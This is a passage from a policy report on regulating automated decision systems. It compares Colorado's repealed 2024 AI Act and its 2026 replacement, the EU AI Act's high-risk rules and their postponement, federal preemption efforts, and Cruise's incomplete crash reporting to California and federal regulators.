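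A lawsuit can go further than an audit in other ways. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents and data that an outsider would never see. If they prove a disparity by race or sex, the defendant must produce evidence that the tool works, showing that the selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. The defence is easier in age cases, where the defendant only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

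But litigation is slow and depends on someone noticing a pattern. Mobley had a hundred rejections and a telling timestamp, while most applicants have one unexplained refusal. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, so applicants can also expect less federal help, although the order does not stop private lawsuits.

The two routes can also conflict. An applicant like Mobley could use a published impact ratio of 0.67 as evidence, which gives a cautious employer a reason not to publish it. Legislators could give some legal protection to employers who audit honestly and fix the problems they find, but generous protection would leave injured applicants without a remedy. Colorado tried a version of this bargain in a 2024 law covering a much wider set of decisions.

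## Colorado's AI Act, repealed before it took effect

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first broad state law on private companies' use of AI. It combined most of the guardrails that other governments had tried separately. Companies would have owed people a duty of care, and would have had to assess their systems every year, explain their decisions and report discrimination to the state attorney general. Colorado never enforced the law and replaced it two years later with a much narrower one.

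### What the 2024 Act required

The Act applied to decisions about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in one, meaning that it helped to make the decision and could change the result. The Act required developers and deployers of such systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differences in treatment or impact by race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics. Developers and deployers did not breach this duty if a system made mistakes equally often for every group, but people affected by its decisions could still demand an explanation and appeal.

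Suppose a Denver trucking company with 400 employees buys software that scores job applicants. Its recruiters give the score less weight than an interview, so New York City's law would not require an audit. Under the Colorado Act, the tool would have been high-risk because the score could change who got the job.

The vendor would have had to give the company documents on the tool's uses, limitations and training data, and on how it had checked the tool for performance and discrimination. The company would then have had to set up a risk management programme, a policy naming the staff and procedures for finding and reducing discrimination. The programme would have had to be reasonable given the company's size and a recognised standard, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

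The company also had to write an impact assessment when it introduced the tool, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days of any substantial change. Among other things, each assessment had to cover the risk of discrimination and how the company monitored the results. A separate yearly review had to confirm that the tool was not causing discrimination.

Applicants would have received a notice before the decision. The company would have had to tell those it rejected the main reasons, how much the score contributed, what data the tool used, and where that data came from. Those applicants could have corrected wrong data and appealed the decision, to a human if that was technically feasible.

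If the company discovered that the tool had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The vendor had the same deadline after finding discrimination in its own tests or receiving a credible report from a customer, and it also had to warn its other known customers. This reporting requirement could have been one of the Act's most useful provisions, because a vendor could see patterns across hundreds of customers. But a company that didn't check carefully for discrimination would have had nothing to report.

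If the attorney general sued a company that had met these duties, the court would presume that the company had taken reasonable care, and the state would have to prove otherwise. A separate defence covered companies that found a violation through testing or internal review, fixed it and followed a recognised standard. Neither protection applied in private discrimination lawsuits, so rejected applicants kept their existing remedies, and an employer that recorded a disparity in its assessment still risked having the document used as evidence in court.

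The Act did not explicitly require a bias test. The assessment had to include "any metrics" the company used, but a company might have used none, and nobody outside the company had to check the assessment. The attorney general could demand a copy, but the public could not get one under the state's open-records law. The attorney general might have argued that reasonable care requires a bias test, as the FTC did against Rite Aid.

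### Delay, a lawsuit and a replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024 but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. He disliked that it regulated a system's results regardless of intent, and worried that separate state laws would hold back innovation. The Act was due to start on 1 February 2026. Legislators tried to rewrite it in a special session in August 2025, but the talks failed, largely over how developers and deployers would share liability. They agreed only to delay the start to 30 June 2026 (later update to Werner, 2024, *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*).

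Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the Act in federal court in April 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April the court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement during the case. The order did not settle whether the Act was lawful.

By then a working group convened by Polis had drafted a replacement that relied on disclosure instead of internal risk management, according to Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that the legislature passed a bill along these lines with broad support from both parties, and that Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legally, the old duties were still due to apply from 30 June until then. Attorney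 General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce them over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and the Act gave nobody else the power to enforce them.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination; meeting the Act's duties creates a presumption of care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Assessment | Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | None; developers must give deployers documentation |
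| Reporting | Companies report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | None by companies |
| Notice | Before the decision, normally sent directly to the person | Before use; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation | Main reasons, the system's contribution, data and sources | Within 30 days, the decision and the system's role; details of the system and data on request |
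| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Inaccurate personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, as far as commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defence for companies that find and fix violations | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to fix a violation |

Under the 2026 Act, the trucking company can put a notice on its careers page and do nothing more until it rejects an applicant. It then has 30 days to describe the decision and the score's role in it. If the software misread the applicant's employment dates, the applicant can have them corrected and ask a person to reconsider. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, look at the underlying evidence and not simply defer to the score. The 2026 Act defines human review more exactly than the 2024 Act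 did, but it requires review only where "commercially reasonable", which gives employers a reason to refuse that the 2024 Act's "technically feasible" did not.

The 2026 Act is less effective at exposing patterns of discrimination. If the tool advances women at half the rate of men, each rejected woman learns only about her own case. Someone would have to compare the two groups to see the disparity, and the new law does not require anyone to do that. An applicant who suspects discrimination would still have to sue under other laws, as Derek Mobley did.

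The 2026 Act does help such an applicant by stating that a developer, as well as a deployer, may be liable under state discrimination law for a decision its system materially influenced. Mobley had to argue that point in court. Courts must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. The Act also voids contract terms that require one party to cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. Holland & Knight (2026) said this change required immediate review of contracts with AI vendors.

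The new law also covers less of health care. A Colorado hospital that uses a sepsis alert will have to give its patients little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

### The rules still to settle

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. His office published a first draft in August and a revised one on 6 October, then held a hearing on 26 October. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would require companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, restoring a duty the new statute does not spell out.

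The most contested rule concerns which tools the law covers. The law covers a system if its output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The department offered two competing tests for this, and the choice between them would decide whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The October draft presumes influence whenever the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and made a decision consistent with it.

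The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) points out that a careful recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption. That is true, but a recruiter who approves every recommendation without reading it would produce the same record, and only the employer has evidence of which happened. The draft lets an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. A better test is to hide the score from recruiters for a random sample of applicants. If those applicants advance at about the same rate as others with similar scores, the tool probably has little influence.

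On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the new law's start date in *A view from DC*. The main uncertainty is xAI's lawsuit. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* that the lawsuit could delay the new law, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that it was continuing in early October. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a repealed law, so xAI would probably have to challenge the replacement. That may be harder, because the replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

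### What the Act would have cost

Small companies feared the 2024 Act most. If an impact assessment costs $20,000 a year regardless of how many jobs the tool helps fill, an employer that hires 20 people a year pays $1,000 per hire, while one that hires 2,000 pays $10.

Legislators had partly addressed the cost objection. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need a risk programme, an impact assessment or a public summary if it used the tool as the developer intended and did not train it on its own data. Larger deployers could cover similar systems with one assessment, or reuse one written for another law. Developers had no small-business exemption, so a five-person start-up selling hiring software had the same duties as Workday. The objection is therefore much stronger for small developers than for the shops and restaurants that might use their products.

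The 2026 Act has no exemptions based on size, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. This is less of a burden on small deployers than it sounds, because the duties they used to be exempt from no longer exist.

In October Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what even the narrower rules would cost businesses, and asked for one. The request is reasonable, because without an estimate nobody can say whether the benefits justify the expense. The Chamber also wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the compliance deadline. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups raised similar concerns about timing at the hearing. Weiser's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but that promise does not bind a future attorney general.

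The 2026 Act gives Colorado's Department of Law only $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it will need 0.4 of an extra employee. New York City has already shown the risk of having a regulator with few resources wait for complaints. Colorado's penalties can be much larger, at up to $20,000 for each violation, with each affected consumer counted separately, but they will deter little if companies think nobody will check whether they comply.

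### Vague duties and other companies' systems

Businesses also complained that they could not tell what "reasonable care" or "reasonably foreseeable" risk would mean for an algorithm. Courts have applied reasonable care to new technologies for more than a century, and the presumption was meant to give companies more certainty than waiting for a judge to rule. But to earn it a company needed a "reasonable" risk programme, so it had to satisfy one vague standard to gain protection under another. The attorney general could have clarified the duties through rules, but he never finalised any under the 2024 Act.

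The complaint about liability for others' systems seems to have the most merit. An employer had to assess a tool it had not built and often could not inspect, using documents from which the developer could withhold trade secrets. The developer could not control how customers used the tool's scores. The 2024 Act limited the developer's duty to the uses it intended and had agreed to in contracts, but did not specify how to divide responsibility when both were at fault. The 2026 Act divides fault between them and spares the developer liability for uses it did not intend, document or advertise. Legislators could have made that change without dropping the impact assessments.

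Consumer groups reply that companies already have most of the information and control. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, wrote with two other groups that automated decisions expose people to risks hidden inside a corporate "black box". On this view, an assessment makes the employer look for a problem that the applicant cannot see. EPIC (2026) had pressed for protection from algorithmic discrimination throughout the legislative debate. According to EPIC, its counsel Kara Williams told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

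The 2024 Act never took effect, so both sides could only predict what it would do. No company completed an assessment under it, no attorney general tested its definitions in court, and no applicant won an appeal. Its repeal is good evidence that such a law is hard to keep on the books, but very weak evidence that companies could not have complied with it or that it would have reduced discrimination.

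### Congress and the state laws

While Colorado was rewriting its law, Congress considered making it unenforceable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the ban, arguing that it would remove state protections without replacing them with comparable federal ones. The Senate tried a version that tied the ban to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to drop the ban.

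When the idea came up again in negotiations over the defense bill that November, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose it, and congressional leaders left it out of the bill. The dispute has since continued over the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill covering developers of frontier models.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over such laws, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found most onerous. States with onerous laws could lose some broadband funding. He also directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the order works mainly through lawsuits, the threat of lost funding and pressure on Congress.

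Colorado's Act was the only state law the order singled out. The order argued that the Act's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. This overstates what the Act required, since it covered only *unlawful* differences, and a disparity can be lawful if the selection method is job-related. An employer unsure whether its method qualified might still have adjusted accurate scores to be safe, but nobody knows how many would have, because the Act never took effect. In July 2026, two months after the repeal, the administration was still using the Act as an example in a federal proposal against state AI laws, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

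### The patchwork argument

Supporters of preemption say a company cannot sensibly follow 50 different AI laws. The cost of working out what each law requires falls hardest on small firms, and a large state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. Supporters often point to more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. Only about a tenth of that number became law, and many of those laws dealt with narrow subjects such as deepfakes.

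Even so, a patchwork of state rules is forming. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's new Act, and Zweifel-Keegan explains how they differ. California exempts most businesses with annual revenue below about $28 million, unless they handle a lot of personal data or earn most of their revenue from it. Its rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement, so they don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

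If the trucking company also hires in California, that state's rules probably wouldn't cover the tool, because recruiters interview applicants, but Colorado's rules still could. If the company let the software reject low scorers automatically, both states' rules would apply. California would then require a more detailed notice and, generally, a chance to opt out or to appeal to a person. It waives the opt-out or appeal requirement for some hiring tools if they work as intended without unlawful discrimination, which gives employers a reason to test them. Mills reports that since 1 October, Connecticut has also required employers to disclose in their official notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved.

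Where these rules differ, a company can generally follow the stricter one. It could use one detailed notice in both states and offer every rejected applicant a human review. Much of the extra cost would be legal advice, a serious expense for a start-up but a minor one for a national employer. Companies already deal with differences between states in employment, insurance and consumer law.

The patchwork argument is a good reason for Congress to pass a national standard. It is a much weaker reason for a moratorium, which would have made the rules uniform by leaving most of them unenforceable for ten years. But a mistake in a single national law would affect everyone, and legislators would have no other state's results to compare. The European Union accepted that risk when it adopted one set of rules for 27 countries.

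## The European Union's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the same rules in all 27 member states for AI systems used in hiring, credit, benefits and other consequential decisions. Developers must test these "high-risk" systems before selling them and monitor them afterwards. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect less than a week before that date, postponed them. Companies that sell hiring software in Europe therefore do not yet have to do most of what the Act requires.

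### Which tools count as high-risk

Suppose a company in Milan with 60 employees uses a larger developer's language model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and sells it to a supermarket chain. The AI Act lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and policing. The list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

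A developer can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a standard format, but not for one that profiles people, as a ranking tool does. The rules apply however much weight the supermarket gives the ranking, so employers cannot avoid them by changing that weight, as they can in New York City.

Developers that claim the exemption must still register the system in an EU database. A developer whose hiring tool is missing from the database would generally be breaking the law, whereas in New York nobody can tell whether an employer that has posted no audit is doing so. The European Commission, which proposed the Omnibus, wanted to abolish this registration. Legislators kept it but dropped the short summary of the developer's reasons, so an entry will show which exemption the developer claims but not why.

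The Act does not cover software that follows only rules written by people, so Robodebt would have escaped it.

### Testing against thresholds fixed in advance

The Milan company must first work out how its tool could harm applicants in normal use and through foreseeable misuse. It must reduce those risks, judge whether the remaining ones are acceptable, and repeat this process throughout the product's life. It must also ensure that its training data is relevant and sufficiently representative, and check the data for bias.

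It must also test the tool before sale, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set beforehand. Setting them first stops a developer from choosing whichever measure makes the results look best. The word "probabilistic" matters too. Suppose the company tests the tool on 500 men and 500 women, and it shortlists 20% of the men and 18% of the women. The impact ratio is

0.18 ÷ 0.20 = 0.90

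which looks comfortable. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 1.16, so the true ratio could be well below the 0.8 that American agencies treat as a warning sign. If the company had required the whole interval to lie above 0.8, the tool would have failed. To pass with the same shortlisting rates, it would need to test about 2,400 men and 2,400 women.

The Act does not require the company to use the impact ratio or to set such a demanding threshold, since it prescribes no measure or pass mark. New York requires the ratio but also sets no pass mark.

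Testing for racial bias requires data on race, which EU privacy law mostly forbids companies from processing. The Act makes an exception if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and the developer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, so the supermarket may check its own results but does not have to.

The company must record all this in a technical file and keep it for ten years. The instructions it gives the supermarket must state the tool's accuracy and known risks. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the file, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger firms.

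### Who checks the developer's work

Every high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it is sold, a procedure the Act borrows from EU product safety law. The developer of a hiring tool carries out this assessment alone. Its staff confirm that the company's quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compare the technical file with the rules for high-risk systems, and check that the design process and monitoring plan match the file. The company then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

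The European Commission's *Article 43* applies the same self-assessment procedure to most of the other listed areas, including education, credit and public benefits. But developers of biometric systems, such as Rite Aid's facial recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to do assessments. Publishing the standards will therefore reduce independent checking, because outside assessment is compulsory where none exist.

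AI in products already covered by their own safety laws generally follows the assessment procedure in those laws. For example, a notified body would usually have to assess a sepsis alert sold as a medical device.

Self-assessment is quick, and there may not be enough notified bodies to examine every hiring tool. The Commission can later require outside assessment for the other areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Until then, each company decides whether its own product passes, and it profits if the product does. New York's auditors have a conflict of interest because employers pay them, but they at least come from outside the company.

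The main deterrent is a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. National authorities can demand the technical file, so a developer that invents its test results runs a real risk of being caught if anyone checks. New York's experience suggests that this risk depends heavily on whether the authorities investigate on their own initiative or wait for complaints.

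### When the employer starts using it

The company must register the tool in the public database and upload its instructions for use. Job applicants could then read the tool's stated accuracy, which they can rarely do now. But they could not look up which private employers use the tool, because only public authorities have to register that they use it.

The supermarket must assign trained staff to oversee the tool and give them the authority to overrule it. The developer must design the tool so that these staff can understand its limits and avoid trusting it too much. The supermarket must also tell applicants that it uses the tool, keep the tool's automatic records for at least six months, and explain the tool's role to rejected applicants who ask.

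The developer must collect data on how the tool performs in use. If it substantially modifies the tool, it must repeat the conformity assessment, except for changes to a self-learning system that it planned and documented in the original assessment.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also write an impact assessment before first use. As the European Commission's *Article 27* sets out, it must cover:

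- how, how often and for how long they will use the system;
- which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them;
- who will oversee it;
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The supermarket is none of these, so it is exempt. A city council that bought the same tool to hire gardeners would have to do the assessment, even though rejection harms a gardener and a cashier in much the same way. EU privacy law will often require private employers to do a data protection impact assessment, which partly overlaps with this one.

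Deployers must send the results of their assessment to the national authority, and public authorities must also put a summary in the EU database. That is more openness than the US budget office requires of federal agencies. But the national authority does not have to approve the assessment, so an agency determined to go ahead could treat it as a formality. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment, which saves work but may encourage copying.

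*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public bodies and that national authorities can require more. By contrast, the Act fully harmonises developers' duties, so that a product lawful in one member state can be sold in all of them.

### Reporting serious incidents

Developers must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. They must do so as soon as they establish that their system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets final deadlines, which run from the day the developer or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident.

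| Incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is illegal conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A developer can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate, but until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

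Unlawful discrimination is the most likely reason a company would have to report a problem with a hiring tool. If the Milan company learns that its tool illegally disadvantages women, it has 15 days to report this, or two days if the harm is widespread enough. Colorado's 2024 Act would have allowed 90 days.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. That should work better for deaths, which are obvious, than for discrimination, because a company that does not check for discrimination will not find any to report. Colorado's reporting duty has the same weakness. The duty to monitor performance makes it harder to excuse not knowing, but the developer also decides much of what to monitor.

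### What the Omnibus changed

Commentators have given different dates for the high-risk rules, partly because the Commission's proposal of November 2025 made the dates depend on when technical standards became available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the EU's official journal, delays the rules for the listed uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12. The table combines these dates with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

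| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot; enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that create non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output as artificial |
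| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Everything down to 2 December 2026 applies today. One of the early bans already affects recruitment, because it generally forbids employers to use AI to infer people's emotions. Article 27 is among the postponed rules. The Omnibus did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, but that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so it is hard to see whom it could bind before then. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risks" have a similar reporting duty, which is already in force.

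The delay will last much longer for some products. If the Milan company sells its first copy on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the product to private employers without meeting the high-risk rules for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The original Act had the same exemption with an earlier cut-off date. The exemption gives developers a reason to release products just before the deadline and then avoid improving them, although a tool built on a language model will probably need a new model within a few years.

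### The arguments over the delay

The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to turn the Act's general requirements into detailed specifications by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. A developer that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, the Milan company would have to guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and authorities in Italy and Germany might disagree with its guess.

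In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were putting European industry at a disadvantage.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost at up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized company and €31 billion for the European economy over five years.

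Much of the gap for a single company comes from the quality management system, which the think tank assumed a company would have to build from scratch. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected to the €31 billion estimate. They said it treated all AI spending as high-risk, although they expected only about a tenth of systems to be high-risk, and assumed that companies were not already doing any of the required work. Both estimates predate the final Act, and nobody can check them against real compliance costs until the duties begin. The higher figure is more plausible for a start-up than for a bank that already has a quality management system, and the Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies simplify theirs.

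Consumer and rights groups opposed the delay. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called the wider package of digital reforms the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The European consumer organisation BEUC said the package would mainly benefit large technology companies. The groups' best argument is that applicants and benefit claimants bear the risk while companies wait for certainty. Discrimination and privacy laws still protect these people, but the people affected first have to discover what happened to them.

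The lack of standards is not a strong reason to delay the rules, because following the standards is voluntary. A hiring-tool developer can assess itself with or without them, and the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards organisations are late. The lack of enforcement authorities is a better reason, since unenforced rules mainly burden honest companies. Fixed dates are an improvement on the Commission's proposal, which would have rewarded further delay by the standards organisations, where industry experts do much of the drafting.

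### General-purpose models and agents

Product safety law works best when the manufacturer knows what is in its product, but the Milan company does not, because it bought the language model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into questions for the maker of such a tool. They found that the maker is responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the evidence it needs from the model's supplier. They have not yet tested their questions empirically, but the problem follows from the way companies build these products.

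The Omnibus addresses part of this problem. The tool's maker and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply, and authorities can now fine companies that don't. A company with 60 employees will still have little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

The supermarket could also use a general chatbot instead of a specialised tool to rank the CVs. It would then probably take on the developer's duties, because it would be using the system for a new, high-risk purpose. The chatbot's developer would have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough to specify this.

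Language models can also give different answers to the same question. When Yorke ran the same set-up five times on 1,200 parliamentary questions, 5.4% of them received a different topic label at least once. A ranking tool with that problem might shortlist a borderline applicant in one run and reject the same person in the next. A single accuracy figure would not reveal this inconsistency, but developers can measure it by repeating their tests.

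AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to fit into the Act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is distinct. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. It found products people wanted, but sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person. An improved version did better at Anthropic's offices, but that result did not predict its performance at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

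The criticism is weaker for the Milan company's tool, which ranks CVs. The company can rerun the same tests whenever the model changes, and the Act already requires monitoring after sale. The criticism is much stronger for an agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and changes its approach depending on who replies, because no fixed set of CVs can cover everything it might do. Gardhouse and colleagues add that many agents are not high-risk under the Act, because the classification depends largely on what the developer intends them for. Introducing a recruiting agent gradually, as in Utah's acne pilot, with people checking every decision at first and fewer later, would probably reveal more than testing it before sale.

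## Robotaxis, and the reporting of incidents

California introduced driverless taxis gradually, starting with close human supervision and then reducing it, as Utah later chose to do for acne prescriptions. California's approach still depended on companies telling regulators what went wrong. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. The crash report Cruise filed the next day did not mention the dragging.

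### California's staged permits

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars for public use. To carry passengers, the company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which it can get only if it already holds the relevant DMV permit. Companies must file collision reports and a yearly count of "disengagements", the occasions when a test car's automated system stopped driving or a person took over.

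The stages limit how many people a faulty car can hurt while the state is still learning about it, and either agency can withdraw its permission. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, run commercial driverless services in San Francisco (*CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares*, 2023). The city had objected, and its fire department had logged dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews. Cruise's crash happened less than eight weeks after the vote.

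### What Cruise left out

According to the California DMV's (2023) order suspending Cruise, an unknown driver hit a woman in a crosswalk at about 9.30 pm, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, reaching 7 mph before it stopped again. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explained that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The cars were supposed to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision, but this one should have stayed where it was.

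Cruise contacted three regulators the next day, including the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging to any of them.

| Agency | Cruise's account on 3 October | Full video received |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary and a written report, both without the dragging; a video that failed to play to the end | 3 October |
| DMV | A video that ended when the car first stopped | 13 October |
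| CPUC | A phone call describing a car that stopped at once and contacted remote staff | 19 October |

The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise repeated the omission in a follow-up report to NHTSA on 11 October and corrected it only on 3 November. In between, it published a blog post claiming it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, which the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called misleading.

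A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed much of this on poor leadership, an adversarial attitude towards regulators and a bad internet connection during the video calls. Although the connection could explain why a video froze, it could not explain the two written reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

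### The fines and the lost permit

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among its reasons. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Two days after the suspension, it stopped driverless operations everywhere, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars, which meant installing an update.

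The fines came later, totalled $2.1 million, and probably hurt Cruise far less than the suspension did. Cruise paid the CPUC the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. It also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA under a September 2024 settlement and $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. It cited the cost and the competition, but Cruise was badly placed to compete after losing its main market for months.

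The settlement, NHTSA's *Consent Order*, also required Cruise to report every 90 days on the miles it drove in each postal area, its software changes, its known traffic violations, and the safety results that would lead it to expand or shrink the service. General Motors abandoned the robotaxis less than three months later, so these reports cannot have covered much driving.

### The federal crash-reporting order

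NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, but it can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. To find defects in automated driving, it ordered 108 companies in June 2021 to report crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and driver assistance that can steer and brake while a human watches the road.

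The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if any of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car;
- an airbag inflated;
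- a tow truck took a vehicle away (for automated driving systems only).

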